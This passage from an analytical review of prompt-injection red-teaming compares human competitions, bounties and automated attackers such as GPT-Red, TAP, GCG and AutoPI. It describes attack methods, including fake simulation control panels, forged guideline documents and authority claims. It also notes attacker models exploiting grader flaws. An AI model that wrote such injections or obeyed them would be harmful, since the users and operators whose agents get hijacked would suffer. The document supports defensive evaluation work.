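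Otherwise, the ranking of techniques shows little. Most of the rates lie between 3.0% and 4.3%, close to the overall rate of 3.2%, while the rates for different models vary by a factor of 17. Because nobody assigned techniques at random, a technique's position may also depend on who used it or which models they used it against. The best techniques also differed between surfaces, and only one, hiding a harmful command in a chain of harmless ones, was in the top three on more than one surface.

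Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only a few words changed. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues converted the text of successful attacks into numerical vectors, linked attacks whose vectors were very similar, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. This left five families, which they call universal attacks. The largest family contains 63 attacks and succeeded in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. It tells the agent that its surroundings are a simulation and supplies a fake control panel, whose instructions the agent then treats as coming from the system. The family with the next most scenarios is written to look like a formal document that replaces the agent's guidelines. It succeeded in 8 scenarios and on 5 models.

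The organiser's summary of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), describes the simulation attack as a structural weakness in how language models process instructions, not a bug in a particular model. That is a reasonable reading, since the template worked on models from several companies. But "universal" is too strong, because 63 attacks can have covered at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models.

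### What a competition measures

One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family. Three other people each wrote a whole family, and the fifth family had several authors. If the person who wrote the largest family had not entered, the competition would not have produced its most striking result, but the models would have been just as vulnerable.

Participation was almost as concentrated. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of attempts, submissions and successes. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, or more than 200 a day, while the other 414 averaged about 80 each in total. The results therefore mostly reflect a few dozen committed attackers rather than all 464 participants. That is fine if the aim is to find out what determined attackers can do, but a repeat with different people could give noticeably different rates.

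Dziemian (2026) interprets the steady rise in successes described earlier as showing no sign of a plateau, with more effort always producing more successes. This is correct for the total number of successes, but it doesn't mean that people kept discovering new weaknesses, because someone with a working template could succeed again by reusing it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models, successes began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suspect that participants had found effective strategies and begun to reuse them.

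Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that effort was uneven, with 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they trust the order in which the models finished. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and the more vulnerable models did not attract more attackers. The order also stayed largely the same throughout the competition. Every model except GPT-5.1, which joined for the second wave only, received enough attempts to pass the point where some of the curves had steepened. When the researchers later replayed successful attacks against all the models, the main pattern held.

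These are good reasons to believe the large differences. Uneven effort alone is unlikely to make one model look 17 times as vulnerable as another when similar numbers of people attacked both. The small differences are much less certain. The number of attackers doesn't show how skilled they were, and a stable order over time is weak evidence if the same few people kept making most of the attempts. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 1.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5, but about 60 more successes would have doubled the rate for Opus 4.5. One of the most active participants could have produced those in a day or two with a working template.

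The test settings also limit what customers can learn from the ranking. Gray Swan turned thinking off to make the comparison fair to models without it, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If thinking helps a model resist injection, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an advantage and still came last. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters that normally run with their models, so the rates are for models without those safeguards.

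Dziemian (2026) argues that even a 0.5% success rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But the rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack. If an agent reads 5,000 items a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack of this quality, an attack would succeed about once in 400 days. If one item in 100 contained an attack, one would succeed about every four days. The competition provides an estimate of the success rate but not of how common attacks are.

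Human red-teamers add the ability to invent attacks. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, values competitions because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to their targets, while models become more robust to known ones.

### Earlier and later rounds

The Arena followed a larger competition, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and produced the older Gray Swan benchmark discussed in the previous section. The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes, and experts from the UK and US institutes acted as judges, according to Gray Swan's rules page for participants, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, almost the same share as in the later Arena, but the similarity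 means little because the earlier competition included direct attacks, did not require concealment and used older models.

In 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* introduced a benchmark built from those attacks. At that time, attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents and policies tested. By the time Anthropic retired the benchmark about a year later, in 2026, the best models hardly ever failed. The benchmark could not separate the leading models well at either point.

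Gray Swan planned to avoid this by repeating the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and current models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, whose model took part, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October Gray Swan opened its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI had put up $300,000 in prizes and that new scenarios would appear every week until 2 November.

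Another competition ran from 16 to 27 November with 24 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results, reports success rates per attempt from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range looks similar to that of the 2025 Arena, which took place a year and several generations of models earlier. Models may still have improved, since Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, the scenarios are new each time, and the attackers have had another year to learn.

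The safeguards have changed too. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public platform now has guardrails, whereas the 2025 Arena had the filters switched off. A lower success rate on the public platform than in the 2025 Arena could come from the filters alone.

### Prizes, contracts and bounties

An open competition buys a huge number of attempts for very little money. The prizes in the 2025 Arena came to about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.60 per success. But the organiser has little control over how participants spend their time, and the prize rules shape the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition that paid $200 for the shortest successful attack in each challenge. Participants could take over the prize by finding a shorter attack, so they had a reason to write briefly. They also had to let the agent finish the user's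 task as well as the attacker's, while the automated attacks in the same study only had to achieve the attacker's goal. Comparing the two success rates directly would therefore have been unfair to the human attackers.

Developers can instead pay for people's time. Reflection AI bought 1,000 hours of red-teaming from one contractor, Handshake, and 500 from another, Mercor, and used the failures they found to train its model. The topics it lists for those hours did not include prompt injection, for which it relied on automated tests and Gray Swan's competitions. Its own staff, with some help from automated tools, tested other kinds of misuse and made more than 2,000 attempts in 96 hours, under 1% of the number of attempts in the 2025 Arena.

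Contracts suit red-teaming that a company can't open to the public. According to Kahn, Gray Swan runs private competitions in which vetted people sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without guardrails. Developers also invite specialists whom a cash prize might not attract. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes a Microsoft programme that brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts. An expert who spends a week on one difficult weakness may teach a developer more than thousands of casual attempts would. But the expert produces a list of findings, and there is no obvious way to turn hours of work into a success rate that another company could compare with its own.

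A bug bounty pays outsiders for each serious flaw they report. In November, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reported that OpenAI would pay up to nearly $172,000 for an exceptional critical flaw. That is more than four times the prize fund of the 2025 Arena, so a skilled person has good reason to spend months on one severe attack rather than collect small variations. Bounties can reveal that a product is vulnerable but not how vulnerable it is, because people report their successes and nobody counts the failures. A year without reports could mean that the product is robust or that few people tried.

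Bug bounties and competitions overlap in practice. Reflection AI calls Indirect Prompt Injection Black a bug bounty, although, like a competition, it has a prize fund and weekly scenarios. Reflection AI also says the agents run in the same software as real products, which makes the test closer to what a bounty hunter would attack.

All of them depend on capable people, who may be becoming scarce. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He said the platform's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep it engaged. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this claim because it also sells automated testing, but the concentration of results in the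 2025 Arena also suggests that capable attackers are scarce.

Results from human red-teamers already include some work by language models. In an interview with Gray Swan, one successful contestant described a jailbreak more than 4,000 words long and said that Claude had written the fake system message in it on request. OpenAI has gone further by running its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios from the Arena.

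## How automated attackers work

An automated attacker follows much the same routine as a participant in the Arena. It writes an attack, inserts it where the scenario allows, observes what the target does, scores the result and revises the attack. It repeats these steps until an attack works or the budget runs out.

Automated attackers differ in how they revise an attack and in how much access to the target they need. Gradient methods calculate which tokens to change, so they need the target's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Prompted search uses a language model to suggest revisions and can work from the target's replies alone. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model, so it starts each new scenario with skills learned in earlier ones. This method doesn't need the target's weights, but it needs a lot of practice against some model.

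### Changing tokens with gradients

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, comes from research on jailbreaking and treats an attack as an optimisation problem. Let x be the attacker's text, c everything else the agent reads, and y a reply that would indicate success. GCG looks for the x that makes y most probable:

best attack = the x that maximises P(y | c, x)

Tokens are discrete, so a program can't adjust one slightly and measure the effect. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) estimates which token swaps would help by using the gradient, which measures how sensitive the probability of the target output is to each part of the input. It tests a batch of these swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there.

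Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They put 15 adjustable tokens before a plain statement of the attacker's goal and 15 after it. Each run had 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or about 205,000 in all. For the target reply y, they used a sentence agreeing to the harmful action instead of the exact tool call, because a tool call is long and one wrong character can break it. The finished attacks were readable instructions surrounded by gibberish.

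These attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Hofer and colleagues then replaced the gradient with random guesses about which tokens to swap. On the two groups of tasks where they compared the versions, random guessing succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. GCG needs the target's weights to compute the gradient, so access to the weights gave it no advantage at this budget. Hofer and colleagues think the effect of changing a token is too erratic for the gradient to be a useful guide.

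An attacker can also search over random tokens without the model's weights. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a program that adds random tokens to an injection and keeps them only if they make the attack more likely to succeed. The program requires probability scores from the target model. A developer can always get these for its own model, but an outsider often can't.

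### Search by a prompted model

PAIR, another method developed for jailbreaking, uses a language model to revise its prompts. The attacker model writes a prompt, receives the target's reply and a score, and revises the prompt in the same conversation. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) extends PAIR by following several lines of attack at once and dropping the weaker ones.

In Hofer and colleagues' version of TAP, GPT-5 wrote the injections and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, scored the agent's first response from 1 to 10. After each attempt, GPT-5 received the score, the agent's reply and any tool calls. It then wrote three revisions of each surviving injection, and the program kept the best eight for the next round. A run lasted at most five rounds, so it could test no more than about 120 candidates. Yet TAP succeeded 44.6% of the time against Qwen3-4B, almost twice as often as GCG.

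The successful injections suggest why. A generic claim to speak for an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B within the first two candidates. A language model can write such a claim immediately, while a program that swaps tokens is unlikely to produce one by chance. This approach mostly failed against GPT-5. The attacks that worked on it either presented the harmful action as a step that had to come first or disguised it as part of the user's task, for example by putting the attacker's bank details in what looked like an ordinary bill. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details, which stopped attacks that relied on it acting alone.

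TAP's search depends on the accuracy of its judge's scores. Hofer and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with AgentDojo's own checks, which test whether the agent actually took the attacker's intended action, such as sending an email or moving money. The judge never missed a real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported against Qwen3-4B were real, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5. The published success rates used AgentDojo's checks, so these errors did not inflate them. The errors probably did weaken the attacker, since TAP could stop early or use its remaining attempts on an injection that didn't work.

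Some attacker models also refuse to help. When GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, about 47% of the runs that never found a working attack ended in an empty injection or an explicit refusal. A few attacker models wrote a properly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. Describing the task as a defensive security test, along with other changes, reduced this share to about 23%. A low attack success rate can therefore partly reflect the attacker's safety training rather than the target's.

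### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards the attacker model for successful attacks and adjusts its weights to make similar behaviour more likely. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained this way from a small open model, against a newer Qwen model on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attacker's first attempt succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 10.4% for an attack that comes with the benchmark.

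GPT-Red is a much larger project of this kind. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. GPT-Red and a group of defender models train at the same time through self-play.

Each round begins with an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the group. OpenAI made most environments from tasks it already used to train models in ordinary skills such as browsing and coding. The training program chooses where GPT-Red may insert text and gives it a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside address. It also shows GPT-Red some of the context, typically the user's latest message and the original version of the item GPT-Red will edit.

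GPT-Red can edit only the chosen place, such as the body of an email, one search result or part of a local file. It can't change how a tool works or edit files that the agent treats as authoritative, such as the user's standing instructions. A real attacker faces similar limits, since someone who sends an email doesn't control the recipient's email program.

GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack before it submits one. It saves a draft to a file and calls a tool that inserts the draft, runs the defender and returns a record of the run. The record can include judges' feedback and the probability the defender gave to each token, which is more than most outside attackers would see. GPT-Red can also write code to test many drafts together. In one direct-injection task, the defender had to pick out the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red ran five versions of an attack five times each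 before choosing one that made the defender pick the wrong brand. In another task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possible numbers.

Programs and judge models first check that GPT-Red's final attack follows the rules, including any limit on length or format. An invalid attack earns no reward. If the attack is valid, the training program inserts it into the scenario, and the defender continues from there.

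OpenAI then scores the attacker and the defender separately. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, while the defender has to resist the attack and finish the user's task. If the defender only had to resist attacks, training could teach it to ignore every message in the email scenario, which would keep it safe from injection but make it useless to the user. Because the scores are separate, both sides can fail in the same round, for example when the defender ignores the injection but doesn't summarise the inbox.

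### Why several defenders produced more varied attacks

In early experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is common in reinforcement learning. Once one approach earns a reward, the attacker uses it more often and tries others less. The defender also learns and may eventually block that approach, but until then the attacker can keep earning rewards by repeating it.

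Relying on one attack works less well against a group of defenders with different strengths. If one model resists fake messages from administrators and another resists fake reasoning, the attacker does better by testing each model for weaknesses. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks GPT-Red had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that GPT-Red had tailored them to particular models.

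That experiment shows specialisation more clearly than variety, because an attacker could use one narrow trick against each defender. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red produces diverse attacks within the same environment, but it judged this by reading the attacks and gives no measure of diversity.

Training the defenders alongside the attacker also seems to improve the attacker. During self-play, the attack success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to block an approach, then rose when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker had not forgotten how to beat old defenders. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, the attacker did well against the defender it practised on but worse against others, and its attacks were more repetitive.

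OpenAI reported that by the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly all the models it faced, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI later used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use it, but this also prevents outside testers from running it on other companies' models.

### Refining one attack or making independent tries

GPT-Red's practice tool is useful only if seeing one attack fail helps the attacker write a better one. OpenAI tested this with an attacker that had no special training, an internal model without the usual refusals. One version made independent attempts, while the other saw the results of its earlier attempts and could revise its attacks. Both used direct injections against the same GPT-5-series defender, and OpenAI compared them at equal numbers of queries.

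More queries helped both versions of the attacker, but the one that revised its attacks broke more test cases with the same number of queries, and its lead was especially clear with large query budgets. A test that gives an attacker 100 independent tries can therefore understate what it could do with 100 tries if it revised its attacks along the way. This result comes from one attacker and one set of direct-injection tasks. A revising attacker also has to process a growing record of its failures, so each query may take more compute.

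Restarting can also help when an attacker is stuck. Hofer and colleagues found that several separate runs of TAP or GCG broke many more task pairs than one run. They suggest that extra computing power may help more when used for varied restarts than for refining one injection longer. Their finding is compatible with OpenAI's result, since every TAP run already revises its attacks. The best use of computing power probably includes both restarts and refinement, and Damianakis and Psounis found that the right mix depends on how good the starting attack is.

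GPT-Red's training made less difference on easy tasks than on hard ones. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with ordinary GPT-5.5 as attackers on ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not seen in training. The target was a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers could choose which task to try next and apply what they had learned on one task to the others. Each attacker made three complete runs, and OpenAI tracked how many tasks it had broken as it used more tokens. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones.

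Ten tasks and three runs are too few to say how large the difference would be elsewhere. But on a benchmark with only the easier tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 would have looked equally strong, and a developer might have concluded that the cheaper, untrained attacker was good enough.

### Shade and the meaning of "adaptive"

Shade is Gray Swan's commercial tool for automated red-teaming. Anthropic says it combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. Reflection AI, another customer, says Shade's training includes real attack techniques from Gray Swan's competitions.

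Anthropic used Shade in the coding and computer-use tests of Opus 5 described earlier. Anthropic calls the attackers in both tests adaptive, but they adapted differently. For the coding test, Shade practised on the 40 test scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacker against Opus 5 in the same scenarios. For the computer-use test, Shade practised directly on the 14 test cases, and Anthropic mentions no transfer from earlier models.

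With extended thinking on, attempts succeeded at almost the same rate in both tests, but the two rates don't mean the same thing. Although the coding attacker knew the scenarios in advance, it had learned the weaknesses of other models, so it was less likely to find any that are new in Opus 5. This disadvantage would be smaller if Shade could still revise its attacks while attacking Opus 5, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it could.

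Transfer can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. The coding attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model in the line, and in 0.56% against the new model. If Opus 4.8 was among the models Shade was tuned on, part of that drop could come from a mismatch between the attacker and the new model. This is less likely to be the main explanation because the computer-use rate fell by about the same factor, from 7.14% to 0.54%, even though Anthropic describes a more direct form of tuning there.

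Anthropic has used the word "adaptive" more loosely elsewhere. To test its browser extension, it built what it calls an adaptive "Best-of-N" attacker, which tries and combines techniques already known to work. Such an attacker may find a combination that beats a particular model, but it could fit this description without learning from the model's responses. The word "adaptive" alone is therefore weak evidence of how hard an attacker tried to exploit the model under test.

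Gray Swan tested Reflection AI's model, Beam, by replaying 85 recorded agent sessions up to the point of injection and inserting text written by Shade, an automated attacker. Shade had trained against Claude models, so Reflection AI warns against using the results to compare models from different companies. If attacks work best on the kind of model they were developed against, Shade's training would tend to make Claude look worse than its competitors.

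Reflection AI also points out that Shade deliberately explores many approaches that fail, which lowers its success rate per attempt without making it a weaker attacker. Individual attempts against Beam rarely succeeded, but in several of the areas tested, including indirect injection, Shade still succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

### What makes an attacker strong

The choice of attacker model can make a large difference. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP with GPT-5 as the attacker and again with GPT-5-mini, keeping everything else the same. They tested both injections tailored to one task pairing and general-purpose ones. The table lists the attempt-level success rates.

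| Target | Type of injection | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Tailored | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | General-purpose | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Tailored | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger attacker raised the success rate of tailored injections by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6. It raised the success rate of general-purpose injections by a factor of four against Qwen3-4B and almost twelve against GPT-5. Writing an injection that works in many situations seems to require more skill than writing one for a single situation. A tester who used GPT-5-mini as the attacker would have concluded that GPT-5 was almost immune to general-purpose injections.

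Knowing the agent's task can also help an attacker. Hofer and colleagues developed the general-purpose injections on office, banking and messaging tasks, then tried them on travel tasks. On the travel tasks, the injections worked almost as well as before against Qwen3-4B, but none succeeded against GPT-5. The attacks that beat GPT-5 had to fit the work the agent was doing, so an attacker who guessed the wrong kind of work would have had much less success.

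Hofer and colleagues also tested whether attacks developed on an open model work on closed ones. They used GCG attacks that had already worked on Qwen3-4B in 20 task pairs. Tailored attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 24.7% on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. General-purpose attacks did somewhat better on Gemini, at 7.7%.

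These low rates measure only how well the closed models resisted attacks built for Qwen3-4B. An attacker who could query the closed models directly might succeed more often, as TAP did on GPT-5. The transfer test also covered only GCG's gibberish attacks, which were developed on one small model. In the Arena, attacks in ordinary language worked on models from several companies, so poor transfer may be more of a problem for GCG than for automated attackers in general.

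### Success rate and variety

An attacker can have a high success rate by using the same technique everywhere, but the test then shows little about other techniques. If developers fix that one weakness, the attacker's success rate could fall sharply even though the model is still vulnerable to techniques the attacker never tried.

Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI to search more widely. It works from a list of 34 attack techniques, divided into 132 narrower forms. A language model writes an injection for each form in turn. If an injection fails, a judge diagnoses the problem and the model writes further versions that keep the same technique. AutoPI needs no training, and its only feedback is the agent's visible actions and whether the attack succeeded.

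Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with CtH and with PIMiner, which prepares for the test by collecting strategies that work. Their main target was Qwen3.6-35B, which they tested in nearly all of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. Since an attempt by PIMiner takes far more computing power than one by AutoPI, they gave each attacker roughly the same amount of computing power, including training, instead of the same number of attempts. They ran one version of AutoPI that sweeps through the list and another that simply refines AgentDojo's standard attack. The technique counts for CtH and PIMiner come from longer runs than the success rates do.

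| Attacker | Trained beforehand | Maximum attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CtH | Yes | 41 | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | No | 601 | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 32 | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | No | 529 | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

AutoPI's sweep found the most techniques that worked but broke only half as many scenarios as CtH did. More than 99% of CtH's successful attacks included a claim of authority. CtH is the better attacker here if the goal is only to find out whether a model can be broken, but AutoPI's sweep may be more useful to a developer who wants to know which weaknesses to fix.

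AutoPI has an advantage in the count of techniques because it writes attacks from the same list used for counting. Damianakis and Psounis tried to reduce this bias by having another model label every attacker's successful injections without seeing who wrote them. They also compared equal numbers of successes, since more successes give more chances to show a new technique. With 98 successes each, the sweep had a much smaller lead, averaging 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4 and CtH's 16.5. PIMiner matched or beat the sweep on another measure, the distance between numerical representations of the attacks' text, depending on which representation was used.

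The advantage was also uncertain on other targets. Of 41 Arena scenarios, the sweep broke 14, PIMiner 16 and CtH 15. In samples of equal size, the successful attacks by PIMiner and CtH used more techniques than the sweep's. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in the study, the sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while CtH and PIMiner each broke 5. Damianakis and Psounis correctly describe this as 20% more, but the difference is one scenario.

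Refinement worked better than breadth on AgentDojo, where the standard attack was already fairly good. Refining it broke 67.0% of scenarios within 529 attempts, while the sweep broke 42.9%. In the Arena scenarios, the same starting attack broke nothing, and refining it broke 12 of 41 within the same number of attempts, while the sweep broke 14. The Arena difference is small, but it makes sense that improving a poor attack would be less productive than looking for a different one.

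Even a strong adaptive attacker can overlook a technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google DeepMind in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use the technique of faking a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same technique but evidently did not use it enough. A success rate from a single automated attacker is therefore best read as a lower bound on what attackers with the same access and budget could achieve.

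### Invalid attacks, exploited graders and missing kinds of attack

Automated attackers optimize for reward, and an attack can earn a reward without exposing a real security failure. If GPT-Red could edit a tool's output freely, it could delete information the defender needs or change parts that no outsider controls. OpenAI therefore restricts edits to one place and rejects invalid attacks. The company says these checks are highly effective, but it bases this on inspecting examples and gives no error rate.

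A valid attack can still exploit a mistake in the grading. In one of OpenAI's direct-injection tasks, the system message forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though no sensible operator would regard that reply as a successful attack. Another attacker asked for a deeply nested data structure because the defender was likely to mismatch the brackets and break a formatting rule. This is a real error by the model, but it reveals little about whether an outsider could take control of an agent.

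OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like the request for Chinese. One of the six sets of attacks in its direct-injection evaluation consists of short prompts that exploit unclear instructions or flaws in the grading. A model could score better on that set by following awkward instructions more carefully, without being safer from attack. People look for loopholes too, but an automated attacker can find one and reuse it thousands of times before anyone reads the transcripts.

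Automated tests also cover some kinds of attack much better than others. OpenAI says GPT-Red had less training on images and on attacks that develop over several turns. It can produce convincing images, including a coffee shop receipt with a malicious web address, but this does not show that it is as capable with images as with text. AutoPI writes only text, and the benchmark determines where that text is inserted. Gray Swan's test of Beam included only goals that could be achieved in a single turn.

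Outside single-turn tests, an attacker can spread an attack over several messages. An email might first persuade an agent to save a harmless-looking note, and a later message might refer back to it, without either containing an obviously dangerous instruction. *Conartist* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tries to mislead computer-using agents gradually over several steps. It runs against OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use for real work, and changes its strategy according to what the agent does. Good results against single-turn attacks don't show that a model can resist this kind of attacker.

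## Humans and automated attackers on the same targets

Several studies have compared human and automated attackers on the same models, and their results seem to disagree. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios copied from the 2025 Arena, compared with 13% for humans. By contrast, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported in October 2025 that human contestants broke every scenario in a set, while an automated search broke 69%. Earlier that year, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reported results from Crucible, a practice site for attacking language models. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand.

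All three results can be true, because the percentages count different things.

| Source | Automated | Human | What counts as a human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84% | 13% | Probably one stored attack that works on GPT-5.1 |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | 69% | 100% | A scenario that at least one contestant broke |
| Mulla and colleagues | 69.5% | 47.6% | A challenge that one user eventually solved by hand |

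### What the 84% and the 13% count

OpenAI describes its comparison in two ways. In the announcement, it says that people and GPT-Red each proposed attacks against GPT-5.1, and it reports the results as percentages of scenarios. In the technical paper, it reports average success rates and describes the procedure more specifically. OpenAI took a dataset of Arena environments containing attacks written by people, removed those attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones in the same places.

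The two descriptions agree if "scenario" in the announcement means one entry in this dataset, pairing a situation with a single human attack. The share of scenarios in which the human attack worked then equals the average success rate, and 13% means that about one stored attack in eight worked on GPT-5.1.

The 13% is very unlikely to be the share of Arena scenarios in which anyone broke GPT-5.1. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues assembled a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. The collection includes 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, which must come from at least thirteen scenarios. The main competition had 37 scenarios, so people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of them, even though it was included only in the second wave. The 13% can't be the Arena's success rate per attempt either, because that was only 8.5% for the most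 vulnerable model. (The overall rate per submission was 12.8%, but it covers all 13 models, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.) This reasoning assumes that OpenAI copied all the scenarios, but it may have used only some, since its paper describes the Arena dataset as a set of function-calling attacks.

The stored attacks were probably written mostly for other models. According to Dziemian, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The collection described above contains 1,229 such attacks for OpenAI, of which most had beaten open-weight models and only 9% had beaten GPT-5.1. A set of only attacks that had already worked on GPT-5.1 would have scored much higher than 13%, because at least half of the attacks on GPT models worked again when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. Any failed attempts in OpenAI's dataset would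 also have lowered the average.

If this reading is right, GPT-Red had a large advantage unrelated to skill, because it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one, while a person who wrote an attack for another model could not. As a control, OpenAI had ordinary GPT-5.5 write a single attack without access to GPT-5.1, and it did about as well as the human attackers. Access alone made GPT-5.5 much more successful. GPT-Red did better still, and OpenAI found that it kept its lead over GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of test runs.

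The comparison is therefore good evidence that training made GPT-Red a stronger attacker than GPT-5.5. It is much weaker evidence about how automated attackers compare with people, because only GPT-5.5 without access worked under conditions similar to those of the human attackers, and it did about as well as they did.

It is unclear whether GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.1 before the test. The paper says that GPT-Red trained against a range of past models up to and including GPT-5.5, which could include GPT-5.1. But it later describes replaying attacks from the training run on "held-out" models, including earlier ones through GPT-5.2, which suggests that GPT-5.1 was not a training target. This matters less because GPT-Red practised on GPT-5.1 during the test anyway. OpenAI also says that the Arena's scenarios and goals differed from those in training.

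GPT-5.1 was also a favourable target because OpenAI had not yet begun training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, though it had trained GPT-5.1 to respect the instruction hierarchy. Training on those attacks began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The 84% success rate is therefore against an older model without that protection. The choice of GPT-5.1 is understandable, because it took part in the Arena and newer OpenAI models did not.

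The reasoning settings may also have differed. Gray Swan turned GPT-5.1's reasoning off in the Arena. OpenAI doesn't give the setting for its own comparison, although it used high reasoning in its later tests of GPT-5.6. If reasoning was on, the human attacks were tested against a configuration their writers had never seen, whereas GPT-Red had practised on it.

OpenAI also doesn't specify whether an attack had to hide the harmful action from the user, as most Arena attacks did. When the more robust Arena models, including GPT-5, took the harmful action, their replies passed the concealment check in only 24% to 46% of cases. Dropping the check could therefore double or quadruple the number of successes. Even if OpenAI dropped it for both GPT-Red and the human attackers, GPT-Red could focus on causing the harmful action, while the people had written their attacks to hide it as well.

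In a footnote to the paper, OpenAI cautions that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. The announcement reports the 84% and the 13% without this caveat.

### One program against a crowd

*The Attacker Moves Second* mainly tested defences, and its comparison of automated attackers with people was a side result. For the paper, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences add instructions to the prompt, train the model on known attacks, scan the text with a separate filter, or run a hidden check that an attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

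The researchers broke all 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. A benchmark's fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, while the automated search succeeded 96% of the time. The filter PIGuard did best, but the search still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

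The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to break each defence, so these figures show that an adaptive attacker can break the defences, but not which kind of attacker is best. They compared the search program with human contestants on a smaller set of 29 scenarios that both had attacked. Each scenario combined a task from AgentDojo with a particular defence and model.

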